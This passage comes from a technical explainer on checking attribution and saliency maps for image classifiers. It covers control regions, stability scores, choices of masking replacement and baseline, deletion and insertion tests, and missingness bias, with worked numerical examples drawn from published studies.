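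Blacking out any patch might have done the same. The tester therefore nullifies 39 other patches, chosen at random, one at a time, and leaves the modified patch out of each comparison. Suppose patch 25 changes the map more than all 39 controls. If it were no different from them, it would come first of 40 by luck once in 40 times, so its rank p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. In general,

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that change the map at least as much}}{1+\text{number of controls}}$$

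Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls. A top-5 overlap can have only six values, so ties will be common, and the formula counts them against the target. Cosine similarity or Euclidean distance ranks the regions more finely.

The p-value depends on choosing the regions fairly. If the target covers a dog's head and most of the controls cover grass, a low value shows only that the head matters more than grass. Patches from the rest of the dog would make a harder test. Trying several targets also weakens the result. With ten independent targets, there is about a 22% chance that at least one ranks first out of 40 by luck.

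### Maps that change while the decision does not

Two experiments from 2017 show why a changed map needs this much checking. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that gave identical outputs for corresponding inputs. The first classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every value, and the researchers adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the subtraction. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

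Plain gradient maps were the same for both networks, but maps that multiplied the gradient by the input differed. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was the darkest value in each dataset and different maps when it was zero. A one-pixel example shows why. Suppose the first network computes f₁(x) = x at x = 1 and the second computes f₂(x) = x + 1 at x = 0. Both outputs and both slopes are 1. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is 1 for the first function and 0 for the second. If the baseline is instead the darkest value for each function, 0 for the first and −1 for the second, both attributions are 1.

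The darkest-value baseline worked only because the shift was uniform. With a shift that varied from pixel to pixel, the researchers could make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit, even with that baseline. They proposed a requirement, called input invariance, that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the network does.

Part of this result is less alarming than it looks. Zero represented black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's, so integrated gradients compared the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. Preprocessing is therefore part of the baseline in a what-if test, and anyone who compares maps from two pipelines has to check that the baseline means the same thing in both.

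Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the inputs to a fixed network, SqueezeNet. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The label never changed, and the network's confidence barely changed. They compared maps from gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the layers. Even after random changes, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, with all three methods. Changes designed to disturb the maps had far larger effects. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

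A viewer would notice less change than the 30% overlap suggests. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%, so much of the original ranking survived. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random alterations left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. How far a map's centre of mass moved matched the visible change better than top-1,000 overlap or rank correlation did. Adding up attributions within patches before comparing maps should therefore remove much of the disturbance from random alterations. It offers less protection against deliberate alterations, which could move the whole highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it.

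### Stability scores and what they reward

Stability scores turn this kind of experiment into a number for a method. With m(x) for the map of input x, two common ones are

$$\text{max-sensitivity}=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert m(x')-m(x)\rVert$$

$$\text{relative input stability}=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert m(x')-m(x)\rVert/\lVert m(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert/\lVert x\rVert}$$

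Yeh and colleagues introduced the first score, the largest change in the map within a distance r of the input. The second divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) originally divided the change in each entry of the map by that entry's former value, which lets entries near zero dominate. The version above avoids this by dividing by the size of the whole map. For both scores, lower means more stable, even though the second has "stability" in its name.

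In the three-feature example, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 changes the input by 4.1% and the Shapley map by 7.5%, a ratio of 1.8. The full score is the largest such ratio over many small changes. Software can only sample these changes, so its result is a lower limit on the full score. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that this worst case should be reported as well as the average because a single large deviation can matter in high-stakes use, even if the method usually behaves well.

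A method can get a perfect score by returning the same map for every input, as Yeh and colleagues point out. Recent results show that this is more than a theoretical worry. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested their own method, ERIG, against established ones on 100 ImageNet photographs with 50 random perturbations each. These are some of their figures for a network called ResNet101:

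| Method | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies | 0.14 | 102.3 |
| IDGI, which weights features by their squared slopes | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

SmoothGrad is about five times more stable than integrated gradients on the first score but more than three times less stable on the second. Max-sensitivity is measured in the map's own units, so methods that return small or widely spread values tend to score better. An attribution of 1 on a single pixel has a length of 1, but the same total spread evenly over 50,000 pixels has a length of only 0.0045, so changes in that map also tend to be small. ERIG's weights stay close to uniform unless the slopes are strong, which may account for part of its lead.

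A temperature setting controls how uniform ERIG's weights are. As the temperature rises, instability falls sharply and then levels off. Accuracy at locating objects and fidelity (how well the map matches the network's behaviour) both peak at middle values and then decline. At the chosen setting, ERIG's average lead on fidelity was only 0.44%. Myana and colleagues warn that stability alone does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

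Evidence on whether smoothing makes maps less faithful is mixed. In tests by Yeh and colleagues on ImageNet, smoothing integrated gradients reduced max-sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.48 and slightly improved fidelity. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method they tested but the least faithful. Yeh and colleagues measured fidelity by the squared error in predicting how the output changes, whereas Kiourti and colleagues used a correlation. A stable method is convenient for before-and-after comparisons, but its fidelity has to be checked separately on the network in question.

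### Instability in the network and in the method

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. A gradient map shows the slopes at one input, so if the slopes are different at a nearby input, the map should be different too. Suppose the function is max(x₁, x₂) and the input changes from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01). The output stays at 1.01, but the gradient map flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and both maps are correct. The Shapley map hardly moves, from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51). The function's slopes do switch abruptly, but how much the map changes as a result depends on the method.

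Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that a network can give two inputs the same label but process them differently, and that faithful maps for the two inputs should then differ too. In a small network they trained, some slightly altered inputs kept their label although their internal representations had moved close to those of the other class. They therefore proposed dividing the change in the map by the change in the internal representation or in the logits, instead of by the change in the input.

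Kiourti and colleagues compared only inputs that the network scores similarly. Adding small random noise to an image does not guarantee similar scores. In one of their examples, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. They instead trained a generator to produce similar images with the same predicted class and a similar logit, then measured how much the maps differed. They tested two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. An older sensitivity score ranked integrated gradients last on the network with 83.9% accuracy but fourth on the one with 56.9%. Their score ranked the methods in the same order on both networks.

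That consistency suggests the score depends less on how well the network is trained, but it doesn't fully separate the method's effect from the network's. The researchers allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, which is enough to lower a two-class probability from 0.99 to 0.5, and even similar logits can come from different internal processing.

Simpler checks are very useful for a single what-if test. One is to rerun the interpretation method on the same input. Any differences between runs must come from the method, because the network and input are fixed. Another is to see whether the other logits or the internal representations differ after the change to the input. If they do, the network has responded to the change, even if the label stayed the same. Comparing the result with that of a second interpretation method also helps, although agreement between two similar methods is weak evidence.

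The most direct check is to change the regions the map highlights and measure the output. If credit has moved from region A to region B, nullifying B should lower the output more in the modified input than in the original. If it doesn't, the new map is probably wrong about B. This check suits maps based on removing features. A gradient map describes only the effect of small changes, so the equivalent check is to change B slightly.

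### Reading the output and the map together

Once a noise floor and controls are in place, a nullification test can produce four combinations of results. "Map" here means the part outside the modified region.

| | Map stays the same | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays the same | The network probably does not use the region for this input | Other evidence has taken over, or the map is unstable |
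| Output changes | The region contributed on its own | The region worked together with others, or the modified input confuses the network |

If neither the output nor the map changes, the A − D rule implies that the region's attribution was already close to zero. The network may not use the region, or the region's evidence for the class may cancel out its evidence against it. The tester should also check that the replacement differed from the original content.

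If the map changes but the output doesn't, redundancy is the typical cause. The tester can confirm it by nullifying the original region and the newly credited one together and checking whether the output changes. If the credit scatters, or moves to a region that makes no difference when nullified, instability is the more likely explanation.

When the output changes but the map does not, the drop in output should equal the region's original attribution, as it did for x₃ in the three-feature example. Cosine similarity and rank correlation can make the map look unchanged when it has changed. If the region amplified all the other evidence equally, removing it shrinks every remaining attribution by the same factor, and both measures still equal 1, but the Euclidean distance will show the change.

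The result is hardest to interpret when both the output and the attribution map change. If the output falls by more than the region's attribution, the region was supporting other features, and the map shows which ones lost attribution. But a black rectangle can also change both by making the whole picture unfamiliar to the network. In that case, many of the controls will lower the output and disrupt the map in much the same way, wherever the rectangle is placed.

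## Nullifying a region and choosing what replaces it

Every pixel an image network receives needs a value, so nullifying a region means replacing its content with something else. The drop in the tracked output therefore measures the effect of swapping the original content for that particular replacement. For example, a cat's pixels can be filled with black or with a continuation of the wall behind it, and the same network can respond strongly to one change and barely to the other.

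### Fixed colours, blur, noise and shuffling

The most common way to nullify a region is to set all its pixels to zero, which normally means black. This assumes that black is not evidence for any class. If preprocessing subtracts the dataset's average colour, zero means that colour instead.

The dataset mean may not be a neutral colour to fill the region with, because an average need not resemble anything in the data. The average of a red and a green traffic light is a dark yellow, which could be evidence for something else. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested eleven replacements, including four other fixed colours: black, the dataset's median colour, the average colour of the photograph itself and a colour picked at random.

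Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This removes edges and texture but keeps the coarse colours, so it suits tests of whether the network uses fine detail. A patch of clear sky looks the same after blurring, so blurring cannot test whether the network uses the sky.

Replacing a region with noise gives each pixel a random value. Picard and colleagues drew the values either evenly between 0 and 1 or from a bell curve centered on 0. This removes the original content completely, but it adds a grainy texture that few photographs have, and the result varies from draw to draw. Adding noise to the existing values instead preserves much of the original content.

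Local shuffling rearranges pixels within a small area. This destroys shapes but keeps colours, so it cannot show whether the network relies on colour. Picard and colleagues also shuffled pixels across the whole image and scrambled either the strengths or the alignment of its frequency components.

### Averaging over plausible values

Prediction difference analysis avoids committing to a single replacement. It fills the region several times with values that could have been there, runs the network on each version and averages the outputs. With x_i for the region, x_{\i} for the rest of the image and c for the class, the averaged probability is

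$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus i})=\sum_{v}p(x_i=v\mid x_{\setminus i})\;p(c\mid x_{\setminus i},\,x_i=v)$$

The importance of the region is the network's original probability minus its average output when different contents v replace the region. The average weights each output by the probability of v given the rest of the image.

Suppose the original probability is 0.90, and the region could plausibly hold three things, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the network's outputs for them are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.69, and the region's importance is the drop from 0.90, which is 0.21. In *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, Wei, Chang and colleagues mostly use the difference in the base-2 logarithm of the odds instead. Here the odds fall from 9 to 2.23, so their base-2 logarithm falls by 2.0.

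The hard part is estimating how plausible each replacement value is. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) tried two approximations, with ten samples each. Marginal sampling copies the patch at the same position from other images and ignores the surrounding pixels. Conditional sampling takes the surrounding pixels into account by drawing from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve over several pixels at once. The researchers preferred conditional sampling because its maps were more targeted, while marginal sampling gave too much importance to pixels that could be predicted from their neighbours.

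Whether that importance is too high depends on the question. If a pixel's neighbours determine its value, conditional sampling puts nearly the same value back and the output hardly changes, even if the network relies on that pixel. Conditional sampling thus measures what a region adds to its surroundings, whereas marginal sampling measures the effect of changing the content outright.

Replacing a region can also raise the probability of a class, which means the region was evidence against that class. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier version of the same work, large parts of a cat's face counted against "tabby cat" in one network, while an ear counted strongly in favour. A penguin's head was evidence for the class in the VGG network and against it in AlexNet.

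Wei and colleagues saved time by analysing superpixels instead of individual pixels. A photograph divided into 200 superpixels, with ten samples for each, needs 2,000 runs of the network. This took about 3 minutes on their hardware, compared with about 30 for the pixel-by-pixel version. They filled each superpixel with a single colour from the photograph, choosing common colours more often. When they drew colours at random instead, the map of a vulture highlighted most of the surrounding sky.

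The cleaner map, which they took as a sign of a better method, may be partly due to the replacement itself. In a photograph that is mostly sky, most draws replace sky with sky, so the sky has little chance of appearing important, whatever the network does with it.

### Filling the gap with generated pixels

A generative model can produce more detailed plausible content than a bell curve can. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) filled removed pixels with the output of a generative network called CA-GAN. In a photograph of a tench, the resulting map highlighted part of the net around the fish, which an older method had missed. The researchers hypothesize that inpainting helps isolate compact areas of relevant context, but they illustrate this with only four photographs.

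Inpainting assumes that the generated content is not itself evidence for the class. Picard and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. If the tester removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the evidence remains. The model also fills the gap with snow if the tester removes the dog, which adds evidence. In another example, a random mask and a structured mask led to almost the same reconstructed picture, so a deletion test would give the two masks similar scores.

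They conclude that a replacement for evaluating attribution maps should not depend on the image. Sarpong and Commey instead describe generative replacements as the principled remedy for unrealistic inputs, though they note that someone must also validate the generative model. The two positions are partly answers to different questions. Replacing the dog with more snow is a sensible way to test whether the network needs this dog in this scene, but it is useless for testing whether the network uses snow at all.

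### A dark object under seven replacements

An invented network illustrates the differences. Its output for "black cat" is 1 minus the average brightness of the tested region, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The cat is uniformly black, so the original output is 1. The wall behind it has a brightness of 0.8, and the dataset's average brightness is 0.45.

| Replacement | Drop for a small patch inside the cat | Drop for the whole cat |
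|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset mean | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Blur | 0 | Above 0, and larger for a wider blur |
| Noise between 0 and 1, on average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shuffling within the region | 0 | 0 |
| Patches from other images, on average | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Inpainting | 0, if the model continues the fur | 0.80, if it continues the wall |

This network's output depends only on how dark the region is, but blacking the region out has no effect because it is already black. Replacing it with white would lower the output by 1, but white would likewise have no effect on a white object. Integrated gradients with a black baseline misses black regions for the same reason.

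Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, cite a general reason for the problem. Any value used to mark a feature as absent must be one that the input can legitimately take, so the network cannot tell an absent feature from one that actually has that value.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers also use nullification to score attribution maps. *RISE* (2018) introduced two such tests and an attribution method, also called RISE, that rates each pixel by the network's average output over random masks that leave that pixel visible.

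The deletion test removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and records the class probability after each step. If the attribution map is right, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a fully replaced image and restores the pixels with the highest attribution first, so a large area is good.

Suppose a photograph is divided into four patches and the initial probability is 0.90. Removing the patches in the order given by one map lowers the probability to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so the area under the curve is 0.29. The order given by another map lowers it to 0.80, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05, so the area is 0.48. The first map scores better on the deletion test because its area is smaller. Both curves end at 0.05 because both end with the same fully replaced image.

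According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply, while the insertion test favours more spread-out maps, because restoring secondary evidence helps the network recover from an empty image. The researchers prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph. Their own attribution method did best on deletion and RISE did best on insertion, which is consistent with how concentrated each method's maps are.

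A what-if test that removes one region resembles the first steps of a deletion test, and a what-if test that keeps only one region resembles the first steps of an insertion test. Evidence about how the replacement affects deletion and insertion scores is therefore relevant to what-if tests too.

### Rankings that change with the replacement

Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied only what replaced the deleted regions. The ranking of the methods changed so much that someone could choose a replacement to make a favoured method look good. They found the same instability in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

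Insertion rankings changed much less on the ResNet50, across eleven replacements and 14,000 explanations. However, the researchers also measured how unusual each altered image was, using the distance between the network's internal representation of it and the nearest representation of a known image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not. Insertion may therefore mostly reward whatever quickly brings the image back into distribution. On the transformer, insertion rankings depended somewhat more on the replacement.

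Picard and colleagues tested ten replacements and twelve methods, and the rankings still changed with the replacement when they combined the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues had proposed this combination and found it more stable. Picard and colleagues think the earlier study missed the problem because its replacements removed little information.

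### Why the replacement matters even for a linear model

Picard and colleagues show that the problem occurs even in a linear function, a weighted sum of the features, and so doesn't depend on the complexity of deep networks. They prove that replacing features with zero gives the best deletion score to gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. This is because setting x_i to zero lowers the output by its weight times its value, w_i x_i, and all four methods rank features by that product.

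For added noise, they claim that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best instead. Both return the weights w_i, regardless of the input. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 raises a feature by 0.5 on average, which changes the output by 0.5w_i on average. The best order therefore depends only on the weights, but the published result reverses that order. To keep the output as low as possible, the test has to disturb the features with the smallest weights first, whereas a gradient map puts the largest weights first.

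The function f = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 1.9 at the input (0.5, 0.9). The deletion score, following Picard and colleagues, is the sum of the outputs after each step, and lower is better.

| Replacement | x₁ first | x₂ first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | x₁ first |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1.9 + 1.5 = 3.4 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0 | x₂ first |
| Added noise, average 0.5 | 2.9 + 3.4 = 6.3 | 2.4 + 3.4 = 5.8 | x₂ first |

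Plain gradients rank x₁ first because its weight is 2, which is the worse order under added noise. The correction does not fix the deletion test. Changing the replacement from black to mid-grey reverses the best order, because x₁ is already mid-grey and replacing it has no effect.

The second row also covers the experiments by Picard and colleagues, which replaced pixels with noise. For a linear function, filling with noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as filling with mid-grey, whereas adding noise that averages zero would have no average effect, however much the function depended on the feature.

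The result for zero also shows a circularity, because a test that replaces features with zero favours methods that define importance by the same replacement. A good deletion score is therefore weaker evidence for a map when the test uses the map's own baseline than when it uses a different one.

### Removing information while keeping the image familiar

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a region while keeping the image close to what the network has seen. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell as the replacement spread across the image. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also made the images more unusual. Removing the evidence may therefore cause new errors, known as missingness bias, but a replacement that keeps the image looking natural may leave the evidence in place. The eleven replacements they tested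 did not include blur, so their results don't directly show how it compares.

They also gave the network images that consisted entirely of a replacement. A neutral replacement should not favor any class, but the network confidently predicted a class for most of these images, so an image that looks empty to a person can still contain evidence that a network uses.

Their alternative is to build a baseline for each network. They search for an image whose representation in the penultimate layer, the input to the layer that computes the logits, is as close to zero as possible:

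$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here f_ℓ is the network up to that layer, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns frequency components back into an image. The search adjusts only the components' alignment, φ. Their strengths, r, stay fixed at the dataset's average to keep the image somewhat natural. If the search succeeds, the logits depend only on constants in the last layer. The resulting images varied greatly between networks, so one network's neutral image may not be neutral for another.

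Picard and colleagues report that this baseline removed information more effectively than the existing ones while keeping images closer to the training distribution. They plot the gain but don't give a summary number. Part of the gain follows from the setup, because the search pushes the penultimate layer towards zero and the measure of removal rewards low logits. The search also makes the baseline image neutral as a whole, but a piece of it pasted into a photograph of a dog still creates a visible border, and the network may respond differently to the piece than to the whole baseline.

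### A baseline at the point of indecision

Morasso and colleagues also define neutrality by the network's response, but they look for it close to the input. Their guidelines for attribution maps ask for a baseline that meets three conditions:

- It lies on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5.
- It lies within the range of the real data.
- It is the closest such point to the input.

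The algorithm finds candidates by moving a data point towards a randomly chosen example of the class to which the network currently assigns the lower probability. It takes larger steps when the probability is further from 0.5. When the prediction crosses to the other class, the algorithm turns back, and it stops when the probability is close enough to 0.5. The user then picks the candidate nearest to the input.

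The closeness condition prevents the path used by integrated gradients from crossing the boundary several times and mixing gradients from unrelated places. The researchers tested the idea only with integrated gradients and only on synthetic two-class data, including simulated brain images with 53 informative pixels out of 5,290. The recommended baselines gave only positive attributions, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones.

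They treat positive attributions as a sign of accuracy, but a linear function shows that this outcome is automatic. If the class score is s and the nearest boundary point is the baseline, feature i receives

$$s\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

A square is never negative, so every attribution is positive or zero whenever s is positive. Suppose the score is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, again at (0.5, 0.9), which gives s = 0.9. The nearest boundary point is (0.14, 0.72), and the attributions are 0.72 and 0.18. With a zero baseline they would be 1.0 and 0.9. Both maps are correct, but the first compares the input with the nearest point where the network is undecided, and the second compares it with black.

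Copying from the boundary baseline is also a poor way to nullify a region. The baseline is neutral only as a complete input, so copying one region of it into the original usually produces an input that is not on the boundary. It works better as the baseline of the map.

### Twelve baselines on two networks

Myana and colleagues compared twelve baselines, including blur, for their attribution method, ERIG, on the transformer EVA-02 and on ResNet101. The baseline here is the starting image of the path along which ERIG collects gradients, not a patch pasted into a region.

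Fixed colours behaved much like black on both networks, which was the only pattern the two shared. Fidelity scores for black, white, the mean, the median and a random colour stayed within 0.7% of their average on EVA-02 and within 4.0% on ResNet101. Stability could differ even among fixed colours, and the random colour made ERIG's maps on ResNet101 about a hundred times less stable.

Other effects depended on the network. The table shows how well the highlighted area matched the object's outline, measured as their overlap divided by their combined area, so higher is better.

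| Baseline | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| Dataset mean | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Blur | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Noise between 0 and 1 | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Bell-curve noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Local shuffling | 0.027 | 0.137 |

A baseline that works well on one network may work poorly on another. Noise between 0 and 1 gave the best match on ResNet101 but reduced the match by 31% on EVA-02. Gaussian noise reduced the match by three quarters on EVA-02 but barely changed it on ResNet101.

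This conflicts less than it seems to with Sarpong and Commey's view that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for images and that a blurred or average image is more appropriate. ERIG does not multiply by a pixel's distance from the baseline, so it can still give credit to a black pixel when the baseline is black, which integrated gradients cannot do. The similarity of fixed colours under ERIG is therefore weak evidence about methods that do multiply by that distance, and even weaker evidence about painting a region black.

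### Choosing a replacement and reporting it

All this work supports treating the replacement as part of the result, but the researchers disagree about what makes a replacement neutral. Picard and colleagues want it to depend on the network but not the image, while Morasso and colleagues want it to depend on both. Those who sample or generate plausible content rely on the data and the region's surroundings, without checking whether the result is neutral for the network. No experiment here compares all these approaches on the same task, so the choice has to depend on the question being asked.

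| Question | Suitable replacement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network need this object in this scene? | Inpainting or conditional sampling | Evidence that the surroundings let the model restore |
| Would different content here change the output? | Patches from other images | Whether the effect comes from a mismatch with the surroundings |
| Does the network use fine detail here? | Blur | Colour and coarse shape |
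| Does the arrangement of the pixels matter? | Local shuffling | Colour |
| Does the region contribute anything at all? | A fixed colour far from the region's own | Whether the artificial patch caused the effect |

The tester should use at least two replacements that preserve different things, such as a contrasting colour and inpainting, because each can miss effects. Black and dark grey are too similar to count as two. Both replacements should also be applied to the control regions. If both lower the output by more than they do in the controls, the conclusion does not depend on either one alone. If neither does, the result is informative only if at least one replacement visibly changed the region.

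Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution results. It includes the baseline, or the distribution it comes from, and lists the definition of an absent feature separately. Other items include the tracked output, the grouping of features, the number of samples and random seeds, and at least one measure each of fidelity and stability. A what-if report needs to state both the content placed in the region and the baseline used for the attribution map, since these can differ. If the report supports the map with a deletion or insertion score, it should also state the replacement used for that score.

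When two replacements give different results, the report should include both results and the altered images. Suppose blacking out a dog's collar lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.55, while inpainting the collar lowers it only to 0.88. If the generative model drew another collar, inpainting didn't remove the evidence. If it drew plain fur, and if black patches elsewhere on the dog cause similar drops, the black patch is more likely than the missing collar to have caused the drop to 0.55.

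## When the mask itself changes the prediction

A black patch can push predictions in a consistent direction whatever it covers, an effect that researchers call missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small, randomly chosen squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 labelled the picture "crossword puzzle". Other selections of squares led to "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". The crossword label reflects the mask rather than the worm, since scattered black squares look like a crossword.

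### Black patches and missing tokens

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed more and more patches, either at random, starting with the most salient, or starting with the least salient. They ranked the patches using a saliency map from a ResNet-50.

The researchers compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the whole image and needs a value at every pixel, so they painted the patches they wanted to remove black. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could leave out the tokens of the removed patches.

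The two networks behaved very differently:

- Class entropy measures how evenly the predicted labels spread over the classes. With a random half of each image gone, the ResNet's labels piled up on a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and its class entropy fell sharply. The transformer's labels stayed roughly even.
- The ResNet soon changed its label even when the least salient patches went first. The transformer usually kept its original label after losing large parts of the image.
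- When a label did change, Jain and colleagues looked up how closely the old and new labels were related in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. By the time they had masked 25% of the image, the ResNet's new labels had largely lost any connection with the photograph. The transformer moved to related classes, for example from "flatworm" to "sea slug".

This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. A further experiment separates the two. Blacking out pixels biased the transformer more than dropping tokens did, but still much less than it biased the ResNet. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

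The main experiment is also harsher than most what-if tests, which cover one compact region. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that blacking out random patches hurt a ResNet-50's accuracy more than blacking out the most salient ones first. They attribute this to the pattern, since salient patches tend to be close together and look less like a maze when blacked out. Jain and colleagues likewise found less bias with very large patches. Using the dataset mean or random colours instead of black made little difference. Blurring reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly identify completely blurred photographs.

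One of their experiments is closer to an ordinary what-if test. They took 21,634 photographs containing people from the MS-COCO collection, removed the people, and checked whether the ResNet and the transformer still recognised the other objects. The ResNet's list changed more. Some of that change may be legitimate, because a tennis player is good evidence for a racket, but the experiment shows that the problem isn't limited to scattered squares.

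A mask can also hide an effect, because the outline of a blanked object may reveal what the object was. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that this can distort estimates of how much a network relies on the object. Covering a rectangle around the object hides its outline but also removes some background.

### What happens to the attribution map

Missingness bias also affects maps that depend on masking, even if the tester never masks anything by hand. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations from 1,000 altered copies of each image, using eight different colours to mask patches. They compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, these lists agreed little more than random lists would. For the transformer with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because no colour is involved, so the agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are right.

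To check that, the researchers removed the top-ranked patches and recorded how often the label changed. They tried four rankings for each network: one from its own LIME explanation, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the transformer, removing patches ranked by its own explanation changed the label fastest, and removing them at random had little effect. On the ResNet, the label changed at about the same rate with all four rankings.

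The check used black patches, and if almost any set of black patches changes the label, the check cannot identify a good explanation. Its result therefore does not show that the ResNet's explanations were no better than random. After the researchers retrained the ResNet on partly blacked-out images, its own explanation did outperform the others. The same caution applies to their finding that masks from Fong and Vedaldi's search method did no better than random ones on a standard ResNet-50.

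Using the same mask colour before and after a modification makes the two maps comparable, but both may still mostly reflect how the network responds to that colour.

### Measuring the drift

Entropy is a convenient warning sign for ImageNet, where clean predictions spread almost evenly over 1,000 classes. It can miss a change when they don't. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the predicted-class frequencies directly. If p_c is the share of clean inputs that the network labels c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs that it labels c, then

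$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose a network labels half of the clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy". The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. A value of 0 would mean the frequencies had not changed.

| Shares of the two labels, clean → masked | Entropy, clean → masked | KL divergence |
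|---|---|---|
| 50/50 → 90/10 | 0.69 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 90/10 → 10/90 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 1.76 |
| 50/50 → 50/50, but every label swaps | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0 |

The second row shows a large drift that entropy does not detect. In the third row, the mask has changed every prediction and neither measure detects it, so the tester should also count how many individual labels change.

A positive divergence doesn't prove bias either. Even a perfect tumour detector would produce one if it output "healthy" whenever no tumour was visible. If half of the scans contain a tumour and random masks hide it in half of those, the detector labels 25% of the scans "tumour" and 75% "healthy". The divergence is then 0.13, although the detector has responded only to what is visible. To separate the effect of hidden evidence from bias, the masks should avoid the evidence. Sridhar and colleagues did this with brain scans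 by leaving the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked, and the network's predictions still shifted towards "healthy".

To run the diagnostic, the tester takes a sample of inputs, masks a random region of each, using the same mask size and replacement as the planned what-if test, and counts the predicted labels before and after masking. The sample has to be large if there are many classes. If a label such as "crossword puzzle" appears among the masked predictions but never among the clean ones, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Adding a small count to every class prevents this. Comparing two random halves of the clean sample in the same way shows how much divergence arises by chance.

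The result describes how the mask affects the network in general. A mask that is harmless on average may still change the prediction for a particular input, so each what-if test needs control regions on its own input.

### Retraining on masked inputs

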